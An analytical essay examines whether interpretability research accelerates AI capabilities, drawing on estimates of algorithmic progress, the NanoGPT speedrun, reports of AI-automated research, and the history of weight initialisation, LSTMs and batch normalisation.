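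Comparing new algorithms with much older ones inflates the figures most. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that AI companies probably compare their algorithms with those of a few months earlier. Training compute grows little in that time, so scale-dependent gains can't grow much either. If Davidson is right, a company's statement that its algorithms are improving quickly is harder to dismiss as an effect of scale than a comparison with LSTMs is.

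### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on datasets, but they cite one from September 2026 that varied the data and the model separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger selection from the whole web. The experimenters trained combinations of the two from scratch, with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. Loss on one collection cannot be compared with loss on another, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

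At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Data thus accounts for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. As in the experiments with single components, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The newest recipe and the newest data together improved efficiency about 15-fold in six years, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas 12.0 × 3.7 is 44.

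The experimenters warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They argue that much of it was meant to make larger amounts of compute usable, not to save compute. Many of the best-known innovations prevent problems that arise as models grow, such as exploding or vanishing gradients, running out of memory and training that is too slow. An experiment with small models can't measure the benefit of a change that keeps a run on a hundred thousand chips from failing. By contrast, the experiment may overstate the gains from better data, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. At 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, most of the older web datasets that Gundlach and colleagues discuss are within a factor of three of each other, although the developers of one newer dataset report a tenfold gain.

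P1 refers to "more data", but the experiment measured the combined effect of more data and better-chosen data. UltraFineWeb is larger than OpenWebText, but it was also filtered with a classifier trained to predict which pages would make a model better. As Rogers argues, this kind of filtering can bring human judgement back in, though the method is still general, because the same classifier can sort any amount of text. If P1 is read as a claim about quantity alone, then not all of the factor of 12 supports it.

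### Estimates for recent years

Recent estimates of software progress are higher than the historical ones. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, puts many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same one. It separates the effect of software from that of training compute, and finds that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. The 2026 Epoch AI newsletter gives a guess of about ten times less once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 2 and 50. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well.

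The training compute of notable models has grown by about 4.1 times a year, according to a 2024 estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Comparing this growth with the different guesses for software gives the following shares of progress.

| Software progress per year | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of the newsletter's range) | 67% |
| 6 times (*Rosetta Stone*) | 44% |
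| 10 times (the newsletter's best guess) | 38% |
| 50 times (high end of the range) | 27% |

So compute probably no longer supplies most of the growth, but the range is wide enough that it still might. The newsletter's author also distrusts the numbers. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have used compute about a million times more efficiently, yet the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. The author thinks better data and scale-dependent changes explain most of the difference, but isn't sure that even these are enough. A direct comparison implies slower progress, of two to five times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

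*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, gives an even higher estimate. It finds that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the post objected that the result rests mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms by using a great deal of compute. Other developers could match such models with much less compute by removing the waste. That reduction is real, but it is weaker evidence of progress among developers who were already efficient.

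The strongest evidence that the balance has shifted toward algorithms comes from Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling rule and now chief science officer at Anthropic. In December 2026 he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories pace their work by pretraining loss, the loss a model reaches before post-training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally guessed. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that this total includes reinforcement learning, and a commenter there added that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have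 used more. The figure is an upper limit and doesn't show how fast training compute grew, so it can't by itself establish how much of the progress came from compute.

Kaplan's comparison of models, reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, shows that some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with near-identical losses rise from 130 to 140. The pretraining measurements by Ho, Gundlach and their colleagues could not have detected gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best models began improving nearly twice as fast in April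 2024, about when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

Pretraining has since sped up as well. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and put its unused compute to work. If so, the acceleration need not reflect a burst of new algorithms, and we can't tell from the loss curve how much came from software and how much from compute, because both increased together.

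Training runs are also not the only use of compute. Developers find better software by running experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up software progress by 37% even if research effort stays the same. Kaplan also still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A defender of P1 can fairly say that some of the progress counted as software in the estimates came from using compute for experiments. But P1 is a different claim, about the compute used for training. The defender's point also leaves open how many of the experiments began with an understanding of what networks do.

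### What is left of "it is mostly compute"

If P1 is about raw training compute, it is true of the decade before 2023, when compute accounted for roughly two thirds of progress, but probably false of the years since. Someone who cites the bitter lesson in 2026 to show that ideas contribute little to capabilities is relying on evidence from before 2023.

P1 is broader because it also counts data and general methods, and it is consistent with nearly everything above. The transformer works on any sequence of tokens, the Chinchilla rule is advice about how to scale, Sutton recommends reinforcement learning, and filters for training text work on any subject. None of these builds in knowledge of a domain the way the old chess programs did. But this broad reading helps the reply less, because a person still has to think of each general method, and the measurements show that a few such ideas contributed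 more than all the small refinements together.

The figures allow a fair comparison for *g*, the size of the gain from a lasting change. Training compute grows 4.1 times a year, so it takes about three months to grow by a factor of 1.44, the gain from rotary encodings. If interpretability produced an improvement of that size, developers would reach a given capability about three months early. At the scale of 2023, the step from LSTMs to transformers was worth more than four years of growth in compute. The reply is therefore convincing for ordinary refinements, but it does little to address changes that alter how fast the loss falls with scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such a scale-dependent innovation may look modest in small runs, or even make a small model worse, so a researcher who tests a new idea on a small model before publishing it may not learn whether it is an ordinary refinement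 or a scale-dependent change.

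## How much of that software progress came from understanding rather than trial and error?

Measurements of software progress show how much compute an improvement saves, not how anyone found it. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, sort innovations by whether their benefit changes with scale. Testing P2, the premise that most improvements other than scale come from empirical search without an explanation, therefore requires combining these measurements with the history of each innovation. The histories mostly support the reply, because inspecting trained networks produced only a small part of the gains measured up to 2023. They support P2 less well, because the largest single gain began with an argument about hardware and mathematics contributed to several others.

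### Three routes to an improvement

- In mathematical theory, researchers derive a change from equations, as Su and colleagues derived rotary encodings.
- In measurement of internals, they record activations, attention scores or similar quantities inside a network, and change the design because of what they see. Interpretability belongs here, but so does simple monitoring, such as plotting the average size of a layer's activations.
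- In empirical search, they try variants and keep whichever gets the lowest loss or the best benchmark score.

Nearly every improvement involves some trial and error, because developers test a change before they adopt it. It is more useful to ask whether the idea came from theory, measurement, or trial and error. Theory and measurement both involve understanding, so successes of either kind count against P2. But only improvements that came from measuring a model's internals bear on the worry about interpretability, because an improvement derived from theory alone is no evidence that interpretability papers help capabilities.

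### Where the largest improvements came from

Researchers developed attention to fix a failure they had seen in tests. Early neural translation systems compressed each sentence into a single list of numbers, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio guessed that this list was the bottleneck and let the system look back at every word of the original. Three years later Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google built the transformer by keeping attention and dropping the step-by-step processing. One of their main reasons was speed. An LSTM must finish one token before starting the next, whereas a transformer in training handles all the tokens of a text at once, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel.

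The transformer's designers also used a little theory. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean zero and variance one, then an attention score that adds up *d* products has variance *d*. Large scores push nearly all the attention onto one token, which makes the gradients very small, so the designers divided each score by √*d*. They chose the number of heads and other details by comparing variants on translation. "Attention Is All You Need" shows attention patterns from the finished model, including heads that seemed to link "its" to the right noun, but presents them as illustrations, not as the source of the design.

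Hoffmann and colleagues found the Chinchilla rule by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting curves to the losses. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the error in the older rule to three causes: small models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the weights that turn tokens into activations), and the same warm-up length for every model. All three are faults in how the experimenters set up their runs or counted parameters. The work was far more systematic than tinkering, but it did not explain what happens inside a network.

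In 2014 Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam, the rule for updating weights from which AdamW was developed. They combined two earlier methods so that each weight gets its own step size, based on running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. They included a proof that Adam converges on a simple class of problems, but in 2018 other researchers found a mistake in the proof and built a simple problem on which Adam fails. Developers kept using it because it worked. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which plain gradient descent came close to Adam once the experimenters had found the right settings, so trial and error may have favoured Adam partly because people had spent longer tuning it.

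Mixture of experts dates from 1991. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues used it to build networks of up to 137 billion parameters without a matching rise in computation. A small gating network sends each token to a few sub-networks, called experts. The researchers saw that the gate tended to keep choosing the same few experts, which then trained more and became even more likely to be chosen, so they added a penalty for uneven use. Here, measuring the network's internals removed an obstacle to learning, although the measurement was only a tally of which experts the gate used.

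Gated activations fit P2 best. The SwiGLU layer computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through a non-linear function and multiplies it by the other. Shazeer tried several such combinations in 2020 and reported which had the lowest loss. He offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence".

Developers also choose training data mostly by trial and error. OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3 to pick out web pages that resembled a collection it already trusted. In 2024 the DataComp-LM project compared several filters by training models on the text that each one kept. The best filter was a simple word-based classifier whose examples of good text were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. Somebody had to guess that such examples might help, but the project picked the filter by benchmark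 scores.

### A theory that researchers checked against activations

Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is the clearest case of understanding that came before the experiment. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced it in 2020 in a theoretical study of infinitely wide networks, because the usual rules for scaling the weights and the learning rate stop such networks from learning features of their data. Yang and other colleagues later applied it to the practical problem of setting the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that suits a small network can ruin a large one.

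Take a unit that adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight. At the start of training the weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√*n*. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the sum grows only with √*n*, and the unit's output has about the same size at any width:

√*n* × 1/√*n* = 1

The first update behaves differently. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, and it moves them in directions that line up with the input. The changes add up instead of cancelling:

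change in the unit's output ≈ *n* × η

With the same learning rate, a network 16 times as wide therefore changes about 16 times as much at each step. To keep the change constant, the developer has to make η proportional to 1/*n*. Similar rules apply to the other parts of the network.

Developers check that they have applied the rules correctly by training networks of several widths for a few steps and plotting the average size of the activations in each layer. If the size rises with width, something is wrong. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned the settings of a model with 40 million parameters and transferred them to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for the original GPT-3 of that size, and tuning took about 7% as much compute as pretraining.

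This is good evidence against a strong version of P2, since the mathematics predicted a specific number and the activations matched it. It is weak evidence of spillover from interpretability, because the check uses only average activation sizes and doesn't require knowing what the network has learned. μP also makes empirical search more useful rather than replacing it, because developers can experiment on small models and trust the results for larger ones.

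### A ceiling on what inspection contributed

We can use the log shares that Gundlach and colleagues published to calculate the most that studying models' internals could have added to software progress in their accounting for 2012 to 2023.

| Source of software progress | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale | Main origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% | Tests of behaviour and an argument about parallel hardware |
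| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% | Curves fitted to the losses of many models |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% | Mixed |

If every improvement in the last row had come from looking inside networks, inspection would account for about 12% of the progress (log 2.6 / log 3,360). Training compute was growing fast enough that developers would have got the same benefit by waiting eight months. The true contribution must be smaller, because the row includes rotary encodings, which came from algebra, and SwiGLU, which came from search.

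The ceiling moves only a little when the assumptions about scaling change. If the last row stays at 2.6, varying the difference between the LSTM and transformer curves by 25% puts that row's share between 9% and 15%. A more serious objection is that the accounting falls short of Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5. If that missing factor also came entirely from inspection, the ceiling would rise to a 17-fold gain, or 28% of the total. Even on that generous assumption, most of the gain would have come from other sources.

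The calculation measures progress as a saving in operations, so it misses other improvements. For example, FlashAttention carries out the attention calculation faster on a chip without changing the number of operations counted. The most important omission is stability. Gundlach and colleagues note that simpler normalisation and better learning-rate schedules saved little compute but made training more stable. If a large run breaks down with the old method and succeeds with the new one, no amount of extra compute would let the old method catch up, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. Engineers also look at internals most often when they work on stability, because activations that grow out of control are an early sign of trouble. Initialisation (the choice of starting weights) and normalisation may therefore have mattered much more than their small measured savings suggest.

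Other omissions from the table suggest a larger role for trial and error. Better data improved efficiency more than better model recipes did in the small-scale experiment that covered 2019 to 2025, and dataset builders chose many of their filters by comparing benchmark scores. The table also largely leaves out reinforcement learning, which is itself a form of trial and error. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models use more computation for each answer. That gain is larger than the table's last row. Developers mostly keep secret how they arrived at their particular training recipes.

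### The record of the NanoGPT speedrun

Research papers seldom describe the ideas that failed, and they may tidy up the story of the one that worked. The NanoGPT speedrun offers a more detailed history. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible, using eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, list the first 21 records, from a 45-minute baseline in May 2024 to just under three minutes in early 2025. These were the largest steps:

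| Change | Minutes before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| New activation function, query-key normalisation, changes to initial weights and embeddings | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 times |
| Rotary encoding and a tuned learning rate | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 times |
| FlexAttention, a library for efficient attention patterns, with a longer context | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 times |
| Extra skip connections, a limit on output scores, an optimiser warm-up | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 times |
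| Muon, a new rule for updating the weights | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 times |

None of the short descriptions of the 20 improvements mentions inspecting the network's internals. The true number that relied on inspection could be higher, because a label such as "reduced batch size" doesn't include the motive, and a borrowed technique may have come from inspection done elsewhere. For example, some developers of large models adopted query-key normalisation, which rescales the numbers that attention multiplies, after they saw attention scores growing out of control.

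Muon shows how theory and search can work together. Its central step takes the matrix of proposed weight changes, G = U S Vᵀ, and replaces it with approximately U Vᵀ. This makes the update about equally strong in every direction in which G acts, where the original update might have a few dominant ones. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had studied such updates mathematically and suggested a fast approximation, which repeats

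X → *a*X + *b*(XXᵀ)X + *c*(XXᵀ)²X

In theory, the strengths should all be exactly 1. Jordan and colleagues chose values of *a*, *b* and *c* that leave the strengths between about 0.68 and 1.13, because they found in experiments that the inaccuracy hardly mattered and that these values brought the strengths close to 1 in fewer steps. They estimated that Muon was about 1.5 times as data-efficient as Adam in this contest. Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2, so at least one idea from the speedrun was used in a very large model.

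Inspection appears more often in *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months*, a contributor's account of the records set after July 2025. It describes sixteen changes, six of them pure engineering. For three of the other ten, it refers to what parts of a trained transformer do.

- Several attention heads often end up doing nothing except attend to the previous token, which is a wasteful use of attention. The contributor added a "smear module" that mixes a little of the previous token into each one directly. The model learned to add about 7%.
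- A head has no simple way to do nothing, so it tends to park its attention on the first token of a text. The contributor gave each head a gate that can turn its output down.
- Layers that look far back in the text relied mainly on the dimensions without rotary encoding. They coped well when the contributor widened their view after training.

A fourth change is a borderline case. Another contestant removed one component from the first layer after a test showed that removing it did less harm than removing any similar component. The contestant intervened on the network's parts, but used the loss to choose which one to remove.

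The sixteen changes cut the time from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. On a logarithmic scale, that is less than a tenth of the speed-up since the 45-minute baseline, and the changes based on inspection account for only part of it. The smear module also builds a learned circuit into the design, so its benefit might fade in larger models. Jordan and colleagues expected the same of some earlier speedrun methods, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. When they scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233 instead of $576, but that version long predates the smear module.

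The contributor advised people to "optimize for many ideas over good ideas" and to test anything plausible without trying to predict the result, but also recommended studying particular examples closely. The change to the attention windows came from working out how the model could perfectly predict the odd web address stickygooeycreamychewy.com the second time it ever saw it. So some of the ideas came from inspection, and quick tests showed which ones worked. The contest favours trial and error more than frontier development does, because a failed experiment takes only a few minutes.

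By March 2026 the contestants had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. According to a later classification of the whole log, relatively shallow changes, such as adopting a new library or adapting a known technique, account for a factor of 21. Ideas taken directly from papers and software account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6. This supports the picture of progress through many modest trials, although a shallow change in the speedrun may rest on someone else's earlier deep work.

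### AI systems as experimenters

If progress depends mainly on search, AI systems should be able to speed it up by running more experiments, even without much insight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI research as mainly this kind of search. Ideas as important as the transformer or mixture of experts arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. With each model release, Anthropic asks the new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

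*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which people did similar work with AI help. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for further training a model. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Both experiments had a fixed goal and an easily measured score, so they suited search from the start. They are good evidence that AI can automate this kind of work, but they cannot show how much of AI progress comes from it.

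One of Anthropic's examples suggests that the "see what breaks, fix it" part often does not require understanding. When an upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, which took two hours instead of the usual two or three days. In another project, AI agents looked for ways to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of compute, but their result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A method found by search can fail at scale just as one based on insight can, which matters for P3.

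The most relevant evidence isn't public. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises METR as finding that capabilities there improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the gains came from thousands of trials or from a few good explanations.

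Models of the acceleration also can't show how much progress came from understanding. Cotra assumes that research labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, and estimates that AI would have to multiply labour by four to nine to double overall progress. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below half. Both treat progress as the product of ideas and tests, with no separate term for understanding, so an insight that saves researchers a hundred failed experiments would count as more productive labour.

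Combining improvements also takes testing. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements partly overlap, so even a researcher who fully understood each change might have to run the combination to learn how much it helped. A passage quoted in Willison (2026) instead describes Anthropic's "compute multipliers", its improvements in training efficiency, as building on one another, and predicts that Claude will discover them by itself.

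AI agents that can test thousands of variants affect the reply in two opposite ways. They are more likely to find a given improvement without help from an interpretability paper, which lowers *n*, the share of the gain that other work would not have produced. But they can also read every interpretability paper and test the design changes it suggests, including those no human engineer would have had time to try. That raises *a*, the probability that someone turns the paper into a working change.

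## Did looking at activations help to train the early deep networks?

The estimate that inspection contributed at most about 12% leaves out changes that let a network train at all, and the strongest historical case against the reply rests on those changes. Before 2006 hardly anyone could train a network with many layers. By 2015 networks with about 20 layers led the main image-recognition contest. In between, researchers recorded activations and gradients inside networks that failed to learn, and several of the resulting fixes are still in use. The measurements helped, but most of the fixes required only simple statistics and algebra, and researchers did not need to know what the networks had learned.

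### Why the error signal vanished

Gradient descent works backwards from the output to find how each weight affects the loss. To reach an early layer, the error signal has to pass through every later one, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. If the factors are mostly below 1, the signal shrinks exponentially and the early layers barely learn, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. If the factors are mostly above 1, the signal explodes.

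Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 thesis for recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step of a sequence, so that 100 steps act like 100 layers. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, outline the argument. Going back one step along a connection multiplies the error by

weight × slope of the unit's non-linear function

At the time, most units used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 whose slope is never more than 0.25, so the factor is below 1 for any weight below 4. With a weight of 1, at most a trillionth of the error remains after 20 steps. Larger weights generally don't help, because they push the unit onto the flat part of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it amplifies the influence of recent and distant inputs equally.

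In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) tried to train a single recurrent unit to remember one bit through a stretch of random noise, and training mostly failed once the sequence was long. They then proved that if a network stores a bit by settling into one of several stable states, and does so robustly enough to resist noise, its gradients shrink exponentially with time, which makes it hard to train.

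Hochreiter and Schmidhuber derived the LSTM from this kind of analysis. They required the factor to be exactly 1, so the unit must be linear and feed back into itself with a weight of 1. They added gates to control when the unit stores and releases information, and the network learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. The design came from algebra rather than from studying what a trained network had learned. The LSTM stayed in wide use for about twenty years, until transformers overtook it by a margin that grows with compute. That fits P3, although the LSTM's advantage lasted a long time.

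Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also reported that random guessing solved many of the test problems in the 1994 paper and similar work faster than the methods proposed there. They kept choosing random weights until a network classified all the training sequences correctly. They concluded that the problems were too easy, since guessing becomes impractical when a task needs many weights or very precise ones.

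Exploding gradients were easier to fix. In *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (2013), Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio recommended clipping, which scales a gradient down whenever it exceeds a set size. Developers still use clipping when they train large language models. Mikolov had already used a version of it, so the analysis mostly justified a method that worked.

### What Glorot and Bengio measured

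By 2010 researchers could train deep networks, but usually only after pre-training the layers one at a time. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) investigated why ordinary training from random weights did so much worse. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units on four sets of small images. During training they recorded every layer's activations on the same 300 test images, along with the gradients that reached each layer.

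In the sigmoid networks, the activations of the top hidden layer soon fell almost to zero. The sigmoid curve is nearly flat at that end, so the layer was "saturated" and almost no gradient got through to the layers below. A network with four hidden layers began to recover after about 100 epochs, their unit of training time, but one with five never did. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the random lower layers at first produce nothing useful, so the output layer learns to ignore the input it gets from the top hidden layer, and training pushes that input towards zero. Activations near zero don't block the gradient with tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, because tanh is steepest at zero. But the tanh networks saturated too, starting from the first layer and moving up, and the researchers could not explain why.

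They then calculated how large the initial weights should be. They assumed that the units were roughly linear, which is reasonable for tanh at the start of training.

1. As with μP, the random terms that a unit adds up largely cancel. With *n* independent inputs that average zero, the output's variance is *n* × Var(*w*) times the input's variance.
2. After *L* layers of equal width, the variance has changed by a factor of (*n* × Var(*w*))^*L*. It stays constant only if Var(*w*) = 1/*n*_in, where *n*_in is the number of inputs to each unit.
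3. On the way back, each unit collects error from the *n*_out units that it feeds. The variance of the gradients stays constant only if Var(*w*) = 1/*n*_out.
4. Both conditions hold only when neighbouring layers have the same width. As a compromise, the researchers chose

Var(*w*) = 2 / (*n*_in + *n*_out)

The usual rule at the time drew each weight evenly from between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*, which gives a variance of only 1/(3*n*). The signal's variance therefore fell to a third at each layer, or by a factor of 243 over five layers. These are the test errors, in per cent, for networks with five hidden layers:

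| Dataset | Tanh, old rule | Tanh, new rule | Softsign, old rule | Softsign, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 27.15 | 15.60 | 16.27 | 16.06 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.76 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 55.9 | 52.92 | 55.78 | 53.8 |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 70.58 | 68.57 | 69.14 | 68.13 |

The new rule helped tanh networks a lot on the artificial shapes and modestly elsewhere. Softsign, a curve that flattens more gradually than tanh, did almost as well on the shapes with the old rule as tanh did with the new one. So a developer could have avoided much of the problem by trying different curves. A year later, *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot et al.) reported that networks of rectified units, which replace negative values with zero, could reach their best results without unsupervised pre-training when they had plenty of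 labelled data.

Looking at activations played a limited part in the new rule for the size of the initial weights. Glorot and Bengio advised against sigmoids because of their plots of saturated layers, but they derived the rule algebraically for a network that has not yet learned anything, so it does not depend on those plots. A more direct clue came from David Bradley, whose measurements in 2009 showed that gradients got smaller on their way back from the output. Glorot and Bengio credited his finding and confirmed it.

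### The correction for rectified units

The formula assumes that a unit is roughly linear around zero, which a rectified unit is not. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out the correction. If a unit's total input is as likely to be negative as positive, rectifying it removes half of the signal's power (its average squared value). Keeping the power constant then requires

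½ × *n* × Var(*w*) = 1, so Var(*w*) = 2/*n*

A variance of 2/*n* preserves the power from layer to layer, while a variance of 1/*n* halves it at each layer, leaving about one part in a billion after 30 layers ((1/2)³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰).

He and colleagues compared the two rules at three depths. With 14 layers, the two networks had almost the same error, 33.90% and 33.82%, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With 22 layers, both networks learned, but the one with the corrected weights began to improve sooner. With 30 layers, the gradients dwindled under the older rule and the network didn't learn at all, while the corrected network did. The benefit increased with depth, which is the opposite of what P3 predicts for changes based on insight.

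However, the 30-layer network's error was 38.56%, worse than the 14-layer network's. Extra depth improved results only later in 2015, when the same four researchers introduced residual connections. They had seen from error curves that deeper networks did worse even on the images they were trained on. Inspection helped them to rule out one explanation. The gradients looked healthy, so they argued that vanishing gradients were not the cause.

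Would trial and error have found the corrected weights? Developers had already found other ways to train deeper networks. The team behind VGG, a leading image network of 2014, trained a shallower model first and used its weights to start the deeper ones. Others attached extra classifiers to the middle layers. He and colleagues calculated why VGG's team had needed this. With the fixed weight size that many developers used, gradients in one ten-layer version would shrink about 17,000-fold between the tenth layer and the second. Training in stages took longer, and He and colleagues thought that avoiding it was the main reason their 19-layer network had an error of 6.5% where VGG's had 7.1%. (These figures count an answer as wrong only if the right category is not among the network's five best guesses.)

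A developer could also have searched for the right weight size directly. The older rule made the weights too small by a factor of only √2, so a few trials at different sizes would have found a better value for 30 layers. The formula gives the right value at any depth, but searching gets harder as networks get deeper. Weights that are 10% too large multiply the signal's power by 1.21 at every layer, or about 300-fold over 30 layers and 200-million-fold over 100.

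The principle has lasted, though the exact rule now matters less. OpenAI scaled down some of GPT-2's initial weights according to the number of layers, to stop the signal from growing as layers add to it, and μP extends similar reasoning from the start of training to the updates. But PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, for years kept the old 1/(3*n*) variance as the default for its standard linear layer. Developers could still train networks with this default partly because normalisation and residual connections make a network less sensitive to its starting weights.

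### A successful method with the wrong explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, attributed slow training to what they called internal covariate shift. Whenever training changes the early layers, the inputs to the later layers change too, so the later layers must keep readjusting. To steady these inputs, Ioffe and Szegedy normalised every unit's input *x* with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the batch of examples in each training step:

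x̂ = (x − μ) / σ, then y = γx̂ + β

Training also sets γ and β, so the network can undo the normalisation where that helps. They tested the method on Inception, an image network from Google:

| Version | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also with 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
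| The same with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Batch normalisation alone made training 2.3 times as fast. The rest of the 14-fold speed-up came from changes that it made possible, mainly a higher learning rate. Without batch normalisation, the network could not be trained at five times its usual learning rate. For comparison, in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting for language models, all the smaller refinements together come to a factor of 2.6.

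The evidence for the explanation was much weaker. Ioffe and Szegedy plotted the inputs to one typical unit in a small digit-reading network, and these drifted less with batch normalisation than without it. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, 2018) tested whether this stability was why batch normalisation helped. They added random noise after each normalisation step and changed the noise's mean and variance at every training step, which made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised network without noise, and much better than the unnormalised one. The same noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all.

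They also measured covariate shift more broadly, as the change in a layer's gradient when the layers before it are updated. Batch normalisation often made this shift worse. They argue that it helps because it makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so a gradient stays accurate over a longer step. Early in training, the normalised network's gradients were almost a hundred times more predictable in this sense. Other ways of normalising had a similar effect and worked about as well, although some made the inputs less stable. The researchers concluded that the original method's success might be "somewhat serendipitous".

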